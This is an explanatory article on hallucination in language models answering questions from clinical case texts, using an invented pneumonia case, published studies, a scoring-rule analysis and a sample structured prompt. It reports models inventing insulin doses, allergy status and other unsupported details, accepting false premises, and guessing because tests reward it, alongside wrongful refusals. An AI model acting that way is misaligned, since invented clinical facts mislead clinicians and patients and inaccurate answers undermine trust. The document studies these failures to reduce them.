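# Hallucination and factual grounding when language models answer questions from a clinical case text

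## Answering questions from a case text alone

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Clinicians, students and patients now use these models to ask about a single patient. They put a written account of the case, the case text, into the prompt, which is the text the model works from, and ask what a test showed or which drugs the patient took. In the simplest form of the task, the case text is the only source. The reply may still contain a detail that is plausible for the patient but appears nowhere in the text, which researchers usually call a hallucination.

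A model's predictions depend on both the prompt and what it retained from training, which includes a great deal of general medicine. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, distinguishes the general knowledge stored in a model's parameters from the observations, treatments and decisions that apply to one patient at one time, on which a clinical answer depends. A model given only part of a record can still produce a coherent answer.

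A model can answer from memory or from the prompt, and it is easiest to see which it relies on when the two disagree. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital (that Poland's is London, say) and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though model families differed widely. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) elaborated the false claim, every model relied more on the prompt. In one model, rewording the question alone changed reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. These models were fairly small, and a case text rarely contradicts what a model has memorised, because the model has no memory of the patient. The problem arises when the text leaves something out, because nothing in the prompt then contradicts the model's general medical knowledge.

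Many medical systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. A wrong answer may therefore come from a poor search. In the retrieval-free setting, the prompt contains the whole case text, so any fact missing from the prompt is also missing from the case text.

### Who asks

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that a growing number of hospitals let clinicians question a patient's record through a model inside the record software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's version, ChatEHR, which loads the record directly into the prompt and splits it into parallel pieces if it is too long. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and had run over 150,000 sessions,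 according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. The typical questions Stanford University (2025) listed are simple, such as whether the patient has any allergies, what the latest cholesterol test showed, and whether the patient has had a colonoscopy. Another use is chart abstraction, which involves copying specified items from patient records into a registry or quality report, where an invented value can end up as data.

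Shah and colleagues remark that many patients also paste their own records into commercial chatbots. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) created 134 cases for testing answers to patients' questions. They matched questions that patients had posted on a health forum with excerpts from the hospital notes of other, similar patients. They consider grounding, the tie between an answer and the clinical data, particularly important for readers without clinical training. Most patients have little medical knowledge to help them notice an invented detail that a doctor might find odd.

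Medical trainees practise diagnosis by questioning a language model that answers from a case text. The model plays the patient or a colleague reading out results.

### One case and four questions

The following case text is invented, and short enough to check by eye.

> A 62-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, on metformin, has had fever and cough for two days. The chest X-ray shows right lower lobe consolidation. He receives ceftriaxone and azithromycin and goes home on day 4.

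Metformin is a tablet for diabetes. Consolidation means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of a lung. Ceftriaxone and azithromycin are antibiotics.

| Question | Status | Grounded reply | Unsupported reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the chest X-ray show? | Stated | Right lower lobe consolidation. | Right lower lobe consolidation with a small pleural effusion. |
| Was he treated for pneumonia? | Inferable | Yes. The word is not in the text, but the symptoms, the X-ray and the two antibiotics point to it. | Yes, for pneumococcal pneumonia, which a sputum culture confirmed. |
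| Is he allergic to penicillin? | Unanswerable | There is nothing about allergies in the text. | No, he has no known drug allergies. |
| What insulin dose did he go home on? | False premise | There is no insulin in the text. The only diabetes drug in it is metformin. | 10 units of insulin glargine at night. |

An answer is grounded if each of its claims is in the case text or follows from it. A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded, so the reply about the effusion fails even though its first half copies the text faithfully.

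The allergy question is the easiest of the four to get wrong. The man's ceftriaxone prescription doesn't state whether he has allergies, and it is only weak evidence that he doesn't. A reader may answer "no" because ceftriaxone is chemically related to penicillin and doctors hesitate to give it to someone with a serious penicillin allergy. But many people with a penicillin allergy on file can take ceftriaxone safely, and the prescriber may have weighed the risk and gone ahead.

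The question about the insulin dose is itself mistaken, because it assumes a treatment that the case text doesn't mention. Answering with only a number would confirm that assumption and invent a dose.

A model can give details that are missing from the case text. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) wrote five cases about care around surgery and had trainee anaesthetists question a model that played the patients. When asked for insulin doses that the case description did not contain, the model gave 30 units of glargine at night and 8 units of lispro with meals. When asked about two antibiotics from the same family as ceftriaxone, it denied ever having taken either, although the description did not say whether the patient had.

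### Support and truth

Whether the case text supports an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true of the patient. If a patient has no drug allergies but the text doesn't mention allergies, the answer "no known drug allergies" is true but unsupported, and a check against the text will flag it. The same check will miss errors in the text itself. If a radiologist saw a shadow on the left but dictated "right", the answer "right lower lobe consolidation" would pass even though it is false.

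Models rely heavily on medical material in the prompt, so they can repeat its errors. On the biomedical questions of *HealthContradict* (2025), the medical model Meditron3-8B reached 91.1% accuracy when given a correct document, 8.7 percentage points higher than when it answered from memory. All the models did worst when the only document was wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of clinical trials, replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison, and asked nine models what the trials showed. The models mostly reported the results as though the substitute were a real treatment. Even with a prompt that urged scepticism, the substitution raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Trial reports are not case notes, but models will probably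 also repeat a mistyped dose from a case text.

Definitions of hallucination differ on this point. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, found no settled definition. They count an unqualified statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, wrong or unverified. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content. By that standard, the misdictated X-ray could count as a hallucination, and the lucky guess about allergies might not. A definition based on support reverses both verdicts. An answer is unsupported if it makes at least one claim that the case text neither states nor implies. Someone who has only the case text can apply this test, whereas checking truth requires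 the patient, or at least the rest of the file.

### Contradicting the text and adding to it

An unsupported statement can contradict the case text, as "He went home on day 6" does, or add to it, as "He had a small pleural effusion" does. This distinction comes from research on automatic news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems and from the journalists themselves. Three annotators marked whatever in each summary the article did not support. The researchers called an error intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added information that a reader could not infer from the article. One summary made an intrinsic error by calling Sadiq Khan a former mayor, when the article described him as a likely candidate for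 mayor of London. Another dated the election to 2016, which was correct but counted as extrinsic because the article never gave the year. Paraphrases and sound inferences did not count as errors.

Maynez and colleagues found at least one error in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. Most often the error was extrinsic, meaning that the summary added information the source didn't contain, and over 90% of these additions were false as well as unsupported. The journalists' summaries had a similar rate, 77%, because writers who know a story add background. The systems are long obsolete, and their error rates don't apply to current models, but the disagreement over whether a summary may add information is still relevant. Maynez and colleagues considered additions acceptable if they were factual and improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus.

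Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, give an example that resembles the invented case. A woman on metformin is in hospital with heart failure and pneumonia, and receives ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Her discharge note records slightly raised blood glucose and suggests increasing the metformin. The model's plain-language summary gave a blood sugar "up to 220" and a metformin dose of 1000 mg. The model added both numbers, and a patient might act on them.

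Clinical researchers have since adopted different terms. Shah and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a statement with no basis in the record, and "inaccuracy" for one that contradicts it. Using a second language model as the checker, they estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary across 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in late 2025. Inaccuracies were thus about twice as common as hallucinations, the opposite of the pattern in the news summaries. The length of the records may be part of the reason. When people reviewed errors from the pilot phase, they found mostly confusions about the order of events, numbers and who had done what, and a record spanning several years offers many more chances for those than three sentences do.

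Additions are harder to catch than errors that contradict the text. A reader can refute a wrong detail such as "day 6" by pointing to one line, but has to read the whole text to confirm that it never mentions an effusion.

### The case text and the record behind it

Nearly every case text is extracted from a larger source record, and an answer can be correct about one and wrong about the other. Das and colleagues show a model giving a patient's age as 45 when the discharge note left the age blank. The note came from a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The hospital's own file presumably included an age, which may even have been 45, but the model had no access to that file.

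In *Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports* (Gao, Gheihman and colleagues, 2025), one model condensed three published neurology case reports into "screenplays" of 420 to 460 words, and a second model answered questions from the screenplays. Two neurology fellows asked 210 questions. The second model declined to answer 28 of them. Four of those asked about three blood tests and one recording of brain activity that were in the published reports, but the first model had left them out of the screenplays. The researchers counted these four as errors, which is fair if the published report is the standard, but the second model was right to decline given the text it had. They also counted 26 answers with content from outside the screenplay as appropriate because all of it was medically plausible, though these answers are failures if the standard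 is the case text alone.

In one of the cases that Trewren and colleagues wrote, a trainee asked the simulated patient about dental caps or crowns, and the model replied that there were none. The examination part of the case description listed a crown, but the model did not have that part while it was giving the patient's history. Its reply added a detail that was not in the text it had and contradicted the full case description.

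Hospital clinicians using ChatEHR choose which document types and dates to load, so an allergy from an older visit may be in the record but not in the case text. When information is missing, the system's instructions require the model to explain that it is absent from the data or may fall outside the selected period. For the man with pneumonia, the model can therefore safely reply that "there is nothing about allergies in the text", but not that "he has no allergies on record", because it was not given the full record.

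### What to do about unsupported answers

How much invention is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. In the study by Trewren and colleagues, 79 of 547 exchanges contained material from outside the case description, and the researchers were content with all of it. They had told the model to add harmless details to the history, because a simulated patient who can't describe his own diet is unrealistic. They also said that the same behaviour in clinical work would be fabrication, and that a made-up insulin regimen could lead to a wrong prescription.

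There are three main views on grounding a model's answers in a clinical case text. The first is that the model should be instructed to decline when the text has no answer, and given the wording to do so. The second relies less on instructions and restricts what the model can write. The third is that strict grounding is the wrong standard. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is different from fabrication, and that a standard that ignores the difference will penalise good clinical reasoning.

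In the check that Shah and colleagues ran on ChatEHR's summaries, a fact counted as unsupported if it was "only inferable by external knowledge". Under that rule, a strict grader could mark "yes" as unsupported in the pneumonia question, because it takes some medical knowledge to infer pneumonia from consolidation and two antibiotics, though few doctors would accept "not mentioned" as the better answer.

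## Why a model answers what the case text does not say

Most unsupported answers look like ordinary clinical writing. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) collects real examples from a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used every day. When a clinician pressed a button in the record software, the tool sent the visit notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and displayed its advice on diagnosis and treatment. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of the responses from July to September 2024 and found hallucinated content in 50 (3.4%).

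The system had no retrieval step, and the model had no extra training or local guidelines. All its information about the patient was in the prompt, which averaged only 670 tokens, so the errors can't be explained by a poor search or an overly long record.

### Routes to an unsupported answer

One response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician had written nothing about hydration. Agweyu and colleagues counted this among eight responses that contradicted the notes. Under the definitions used for news summaries, it is an addition rather than a contradiction, because the notes neither confirmed nor excluded dehydration. Clinical notes often list absent signs, because doctors record what they looked for and did not find. A model that has learned to write like a clinician will easily produce "no signs of dehydration" or "no known drug allergies", whether or not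 anyone checked.

A model can also fill a gap with a typical value, as it did with the insulin doses of Trewren and colleagues' simulated patient. In the closest example from the Kenyan responses, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. The reading was in the notes, but the model added the usual normal range, which doesn't fit Nairobi because healthy people have lower readings at its altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers found eight misread measurements of this general kind.

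Misread abbreviations and drug names accounted for 14 of the 50 responses, the largest group with a known cause. One clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". The case text contained the information, but in local shorthand that was probably rare in the model's training data. An instruction to answer only from the text would not have prevented this error, because the model was already working from the text and misread it.

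Sometimes the false detail comes from the person asking, as in the question about the insulin dose of the man with pneumonia. The Kenyan clinicians pressed a button instead of typing questions, so their study has no such case. The closest test is an experiment with multiple-choice medical questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). When the researchers added a sentence asserting that a particular wrong option was correct, GPT-5.4 chose that option 49% of the time.

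For the remaining 20 Kenyan responses, the reviewers' comments didn't explain the problem well enough to classify it. The overall figure of 3.4% is also a poor estimate of how often a model gives unsupported answers. Agweyu and colleagues counted fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, and the tool was meant to suggest things the clinician had not written. The reviewers found new diagnostic ideas in 94% of the responses. They could easily have failed to flag an invented detail that was plausible and harmless, particularly as most records had a single reviewer.

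### Missing the gap or answering anyway

When a model denies an allergy that the text never mentions, it may have failed to detect that the information is missing, or it may have detected the gap and answered anyway. Here, a model detects a gap if its internal state or its reply to a direct question differs reliably between a text that has the fact and one that lacks it.

This distinction affects whether a prompt can help. An instruction to write "not mentioned" when a fact is missing works only if the model detects that the fact is missing. If the model already detects this but answers anyway, the instruction could get it to say so. Otherwise, a different remedy is needed, such as a separate check of the answer against the text.

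### The reward for guessing

The best-known explanation for why models answer anyway is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student facing a hard exam question. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, the student may as well guess. Most tests of language models score answers this way, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore unintentionally favour guessing.

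In their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also explain why models have so much to guess about. Training on text teaches a model recurring patterns, such as grammar, very well, but it leaves unavoidable errors on facts that do not recur in the training data, such as one-off details. One patient's drug history is an extreme case because it was probably never in the training data.

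A different scoring rule changes the incentive. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. When p is less than t, the model does better by declining. With no penalty, t is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a positive expected score.

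| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays when confidence exceeds | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 85% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −0.50 |

The rule has a weakness when applied to a case text, because its penalty discourages answers that are probably false and does not discourage answers that are probably true but unsupported by the text. Suppose that 85% of patients like the man with pneumonia have no penicillin allergy (the figure is invented). A model that always answers "no" will be right 85% of the time, so it will score higher by answering than by abstaining, even if each error loses three points.

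An examiner who marks answers against the case text removes this weakness. If the text doesn't mention allergies, "no known drug allergies" is always wrong and "not mentioned" earns the point. Even simple right-or-wrong grading would favour declining if the test had enough unanswerable questions, but medical tests seldom do. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Confidence Fails* that most are designed on the assumption that the correct answer is always among the options. A model can therefore score highly on them without ever declining.

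The incentive explains why a model might answer despite uncertainty, but not whether the model has a usable sign of that uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gave three wrong dates for a person's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew. It may have had some internal sign of uncertainty that the instruction failed to bring out, or no usable sign at all. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. To abstain when a case text does not contain the answer, a model needs a signal that the answer is missing.

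### Looking for the signal inside models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal. Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually open a reply declining to answer, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They subtracted the highest score in the declining group from the highest score in the answering group. The sign of this margin, positive for answering and negative for declining, matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

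One study tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of general questions, each with answerable and unanswerable ones. SQuAD 2.0 is the set most like a case text. It pairs a passage with questions that all sound answerable from the passage, though some are not.

The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0 this average was 39%, ranging from 10% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 60% for Gemma 3 4B. The margin also favoured declining for 22% of the SQuAD questions that the passage did answer.

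The researchers next looked for the parts of a model that produce the margin. A language model of this type adds together the outputs of many components. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, and MLP sublayers process each place separately. Because the outputs add up, the researchers could calculate how far each component pushed the margin towards answering or declining.

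The researchers selected 72 to 87 components in each model and gave each an adjustable gate that could pass or block its output. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then ran the process twice more from those settings, once with pressure on every gate to close and once with pressure on every gate to open. They classed components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting commitment, meaning an answer, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. Together, these components made up a median of 5.2% of each model, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

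Commitment components tended to be in earlier layers. Through roughly the first 80% of the layers, the running total moved towards answering, whether the model eventually declined or wrongly answered. It then dropped sharply when the model declined. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the later drop was too small to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models carry a signal that the question is unanswerable, but that it acts too late and too weakly.

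To test this, they changed the components' strength. Tripling the output of the abstention components cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying the output by 1,000 was less effective, and the models still answered about 26% of unanswerable questions. The same increase in the commitment components' output made the models answer nearly everything, which almost eliminated wrongful refusals. None of the changes made the models reliably decline unanswerable questions.

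Switching off the commitment components made the model answer more often, with 31.7% of all test cases flipping from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way. The opposite would be expected if these components simply drove the model to answer. Removing the abstention components also produced more flips towards answering, 17.1% against 7.8%. These results are surprising partly because the names are misleading. A component's label depends on how its effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so an "abstention" component can push towards answering on both, as a worked example in the paper shows. It is safer to say that these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart than that one group makes it answer and the other makes it decline.

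The most useful result for prompting is that the models held usable information about whether a question was answerable, but their replies did not reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier of the same size that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time.

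This is good evidence that models sometimes answer anyway, but the information is incomplete. For Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, the margin ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one only 64% of the time, and the classifier still got almost one decision in five wrong. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples and used the model's internal activity directly, whereas an instruction in a prompt has to act through the same components that failed to stop the wrong answer. The classifier helped with two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but none of the questions came from clinical notes.

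### Gaps that models miss

If models usually notice gaps, they should do well when asked directly whether a fact is in the text. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 50 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified patient records. They wrote 46 questions about what each summary documented, such as the patient's allergy status or vital signs on arrival. They prohibited inference, asked for a quotation as evidence, and instructed the models to answer "No" if the information was absent and "Unclear" if it was partial or ambiguous. One clinician's answers to the same questions served as the standard.

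The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Over all 46 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappas, about 0.5. On the eight questions about the patient's history and examination, agreement was near zero for every model. Dasula and colleagues take this to mean that the models systematically failed to detect gaps in the account of the admission.

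A kappa near zero doesn't by itself show that the models overlooked missing facts. Almost every discharge summary gives the reason for admission, so the clinician may have marked few gaps in this part, and kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If one fact in 100 is missing and a model reports that one and 20 others as missing, it has overlooked nothing, yet its kappa is only 0.07. The models may have made similar errors here, because all 11 reported too many gaps overall. The clinician judged the summaries 79.0% complete on average, while the models' estimates ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%.

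Across all the questions, the models marked "No" on between 52% and 78% of the items that the clinician marked "No". Every model therefore missed at least a fifth of the gaps the clinician found, even though the prompt asked directly about each fact and offered "No" as an ordinary answer. The reward for guessing can't easily explain these misses. However, one clinician's reading is an imperfect standard, and the removal of names and dates leaves artificial blanks in the summaries.

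Partial information was harder still for the models. The clinician chose "Unclear" for 38 of the 2,300 answers, most often for how well the patient had managed at home before coming into hospital. Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only one of the 38, and answered "Yes" to 20 and "No" to 17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on two, and answered "Yes" to 15 and "No" to 20. Both models nearly always gave a definite answer where the clinician saw ambiguity, with Gemini leaning towards "Yes" and Claude towards "No". A clinical question about such a passage would be risky, because the text contains just enough to make a full answer look supported.

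These results show that detection failures occur, at least in the models' replies. They do not show what happened inside the models, and a model that wrote "Yes" may still have had a weak internal signal that the evidence was thin.

### Removing the right option from an exam question

Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose one of the wrong options 80.8% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 61.8% of the time.

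The experiment removed no information from the questions, so this result is not strong evidence that models can't recognise missing information. For example, a question that asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy still contains everything needed to answer it when vitamin C is missing from the options. "Insufficient information" is then as wrong as the other options, and a well-informed student might reasonably pick the least bad vitamin. With the correct options in place, GPT-5 had been the most accurate of the five models tested, at 82.8%. It may have rejected "insufficient information" so often partly because it correctly identified the questions as answerable.

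A case text without an allergy history is different because medical knowledge cannot supply the missing fact and because "not mentioned" is true of the text. The 80.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would invent an allergy history.

GPT-5's stated confidence averaged 0.81 when the correct option was present and 0.69 when it was missing. The missing option apparently lowered the model's confidence without changing its choice, which fits the view that models answer despite doubt. Confidence changed less in the weaker models. Mistral 7B, for example, reported confidence close to 1 in both conditions.

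In a separate part of the study, the researchers left the answer options unchanged and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning barely changed GPT-5's average confidence, from 0.81 to 0.80. The researchers interpret this as a lack of sensitivity to uncertainty, but the questions were as complete as before, so the warning was false and ignoring it wasn't a mistake.

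### How a wrong detail steers the answer

The difficulty is different when the prompt contains a false premise. Earlier researchers had planted fabricated details in clinical questions and found that models switched to answers they had previously rejected. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared such details with bare assertions, using 8,627 questions and three models. They followed each question's options with either an invented clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a sentence only stating that the option was correct.

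Bare assertions misled all three models more often than invented evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after invented evidence and 49% after an assertion. The smallest model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did so 63% and 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 47% on the unaltered questions to 20% after invented evidence and 13% after an assertion.

GPT-5.4 was able to disregard a false assertion, but did so much more readily when it was attributed to the patient than to an authority. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the model's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. When a doctor asks about an insulin dose, the question's premise carries some authority, so a model may be more inclined to accept it than the same claim from a patient. The experiment didn't test such questions.

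Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined when the false sentence took effect. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they chose 40 cases in which it gave the wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence in its reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at successive points, attached the part before the cut to a copy of the question without the false sentence, and let the model finish it 30 times from each point. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the false sentence must already have influenced the reasoning before the cut.

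The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the reasoning after invented evidence, and 72% of the way through after a bare assertion. The model seems to take up invented evidence early and build on it in later steps, while an assertion seems to have its effect nearer the end, when the model settles on an answer.

By analogy, the model could treat the insulin in a false-premise question as a fact and reason from it, or the insulin could override a sounder reading of the case text just before the model answers. An instruction to check the premise would be more likely to help in the second case, because the model would already have the sounder reading. The evidence for the timing is thin. It comes from 40 selected cases in one fairly small model, with no comparable reasoning on unaltered questions, so the late rise may only reflect when the model normally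 settles on an answer. The false sentences also conflicted with medical knowledge that a model has from training, whereas an unfounded mention of insulin conflicts only with the case text.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would use pairs of case texts that differ by one fact. One version of the pneumonia case might say "no drug allergies", and the other would leave the sentence out. In separate conversations, the same model would receive each version with three prompts:

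- "Does this text say whether the patient has any drug allergies?"
- "Is he allergic to penicillin?"
- "Is he allergic to penicillin? If the text does not say, reply 'not mentioned'."

The direct question tests whether the model can detect the gap, the clinical question shows what it does without guidance, and the last prompt measures the effect of adding an instruction. Repeating each prompt several times would separate stable behaviour from chance. Asking about the complete version of each text would reveal whether a model declines every question. Other questions should require inference, such as whether the man had pneumonia. The texts should also vary in length, because errors tend to rise with the number of notes.

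The cases of interest are those in which the model answers the clinical question although the fact is missing.

| Reply to the direct question when the fact is missing | Likely explanation | Expected effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says the text does not state it | The model can detect the gap but answers anyway | Most unsupported answers disappear |
| Wrongly says the text does state it | The model misses the gap | Most unsupported answers remain |

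Suppose a model invents answers to 30 of 100 unanswerable questions, but correctly identifies 24 of those 30 as unanswerable when asked directly. If the instruction corrects about 20 of those 24 errors and almost none of the other six, both explanations are right, and the first accounts for most of the errors. If it corrects few of the 24, being able to detect a gap isn't enough for an instruction to work.

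The direct question specifies what to look for, so a correct reply shows that the model can find the gap when prompted. The model may not have detected the gap while answering the clinical question. With open models, researchers could check this by training a classifier like that of Nguyen and colleagues on one set of case texts and applying it to another while the model processes the clinical question. If the classifier detects the gap just before the model invents an answer, the model had the information and did not use it. If the classifier finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the signal may exist in a form the classifier can't detect.

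## The case for telling the model when to decline

Suppose a model is asked "Is he allergic to penicillin?" about a three-sentence case text that doesn't mention allergies. Without other instructions, "no" is a reasonable guess, because most men aren't allergic to it. But if the prompt tells the model to answer only from the case text and to reply "not mentioned" if the answer isn't there, "no" is wrong and "not mentioned" is right. On this view, many unsupported answers occur because the prompt didn't tell the model which source to use or that it could leave a question unanswered.

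The argument is strongest when the prompt contains the whole clinical case. If the text doesn't mention allergies, the model only has to detect that and have an acceptable way to report it. It doesn't have to check whether a search missed something or estimate how common penicillin allergy is. Without an acceptable way to report missing information, declining looks like failing at the task, and training has mostly rewarded guessing.

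Instructions to decline also require no retraining or extra software, and a doctor or teacher who can't program can read and change them. If they make the model too cautious, a false "not mentioned" is at least easier to catch than an invented detail. But an instruction to decline can work only if the model detects that the case text doesn't contain the answer.

### The parts of a structured prompt

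A structured prompt has five parts: a role, a permitted source, prohibitions, an output format and a fallback wording. *ProMed* (2025), a project on medical models that question patients, uses all five in its prompt for a second model that plays the patient. This model must rely only on a list of facts, may not add or assume anything, must reply in natural-sounding language, and can say "I don't know" when the facts don't answer a question. Prohibitions can also cover omissions. Under the prompt in *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Case Simulation in Temporomandibular Disorder Education*, a model simulating a patient with facial pain may not invent symptoms or leave out key findings.

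Small details of wording and layout can matter as much as the rules. In *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 played a 48-year-old man with nausea, weight loss and fatigue. The model often slipped out of the role, especially when the conversation turned to serious illness, and describing the role in more detail hardly helped. The most effective change was to add the patient's name and a colon after each of the student's questions, so that the most likely continuation was a line spoken by the patient. The model also used the case facts more reliably when the prompt explained in plain sentences what they were and how they were organized. Placing special marker lines between the facts and the dialogue backfired because the model started to print similar markers in its replies.

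There is no standard way to write these prompts. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) notes that prompts in this field range from brief scenarios to very detailed ones, and that few studies give advice on designing them. *A guide to prompt design* (Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues, 2025), one of the few that do, recommends clarity, context, a stated goal, a specified form of output and safety guardrails. It warns that a vague request such as "make a diabetes case" can lead the model to add irrelevant diseases. Its advice is mainly for writing new cases, which may be why its five recommendations do not include a fallback wording.

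For the man with pneumonia, a structured prompt could read as follows.

> Role: You answer a clinician's questions about one patient.
>
> Source: Use only the case text below. You may use medical knowledge to interpret the text, but not to add facts about the patient.
>
> Prohibitions: Do not supply a symptom, finding, drug, dose, date or diagnosis that the text neither states nor implies. If the text does not mention something, do not answer "no", "none" or "normal".
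>
> Format: Answer in one or two sentences. If the answer is an inference, name the findings it rests on.
>
> Fallback: If the answer is missing, reply "Not mentioned in the case text." If the text is ambiguous, explain what is unclear. If the question assumes something that the text does not mention, point out the assumption. If the question is not about this patient's case, reply "Outside the scope of this case."
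>
> Case text: A 62-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, on metformin, has had fever and cough for two days. (The rest of the case follows.)

| Question | Intended reply | Deciding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chest X-ray show? | Right lower lobe consolidation. | Use only the case text |
| Was he treated for pneumonia? | Yes, judging by the fever, cough, consolidation and two antibiotics. | Medical knowledge may interpret the text |
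| Is he allergic to penicillin? | Not mentioned in the case text. | Fallback for a missing answer |
| What insulin dose did he go home on? | The question assumes that he takes insulin, which the case text does not mention. | Point out the assumption |

The rule on medical knowledge is the hardest to get right. If the prompt banned such knowledge, a model that followed it literally would reply "not mentioned" to the pneumonia question, which is a wrongful refusal. If the prompt allowed any reasonable inference, the model might answer "no" to a question about penicillin allergy, on the grounds that nobody would give ceftriaxone to a man who had one. The ban on "no", "none" and "normal" is meant to block that step, but a prompt can't list every inference that goes too far.

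The insulin question needs its own instruction because "not mentioned" would be a misleading reply. It could mean that the man takes insulin and the text leaves out the dose. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to models that search hospital databases. When the records can't support a question, a model earns credit only if it declines to answer and has found evidence of which condition fails. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. It reports 10 units given at 9:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it.

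### What the fallback wordings assert

Prompt writers tend to treat fallback wordings as interchangeable, but each asserts something different.

| Wording | What it asserts | How a reader might take it for a penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | The case text has nothing on this | Somebody still has to ask him |
| Unknown | Nobody knows | Staff tried to find out and couldn't |
| Not available | The information can't be had here | His allergy record is somewhere else |
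| I am not sure | The speaker is in doubt | He can't remember, or the text is ambiguous |
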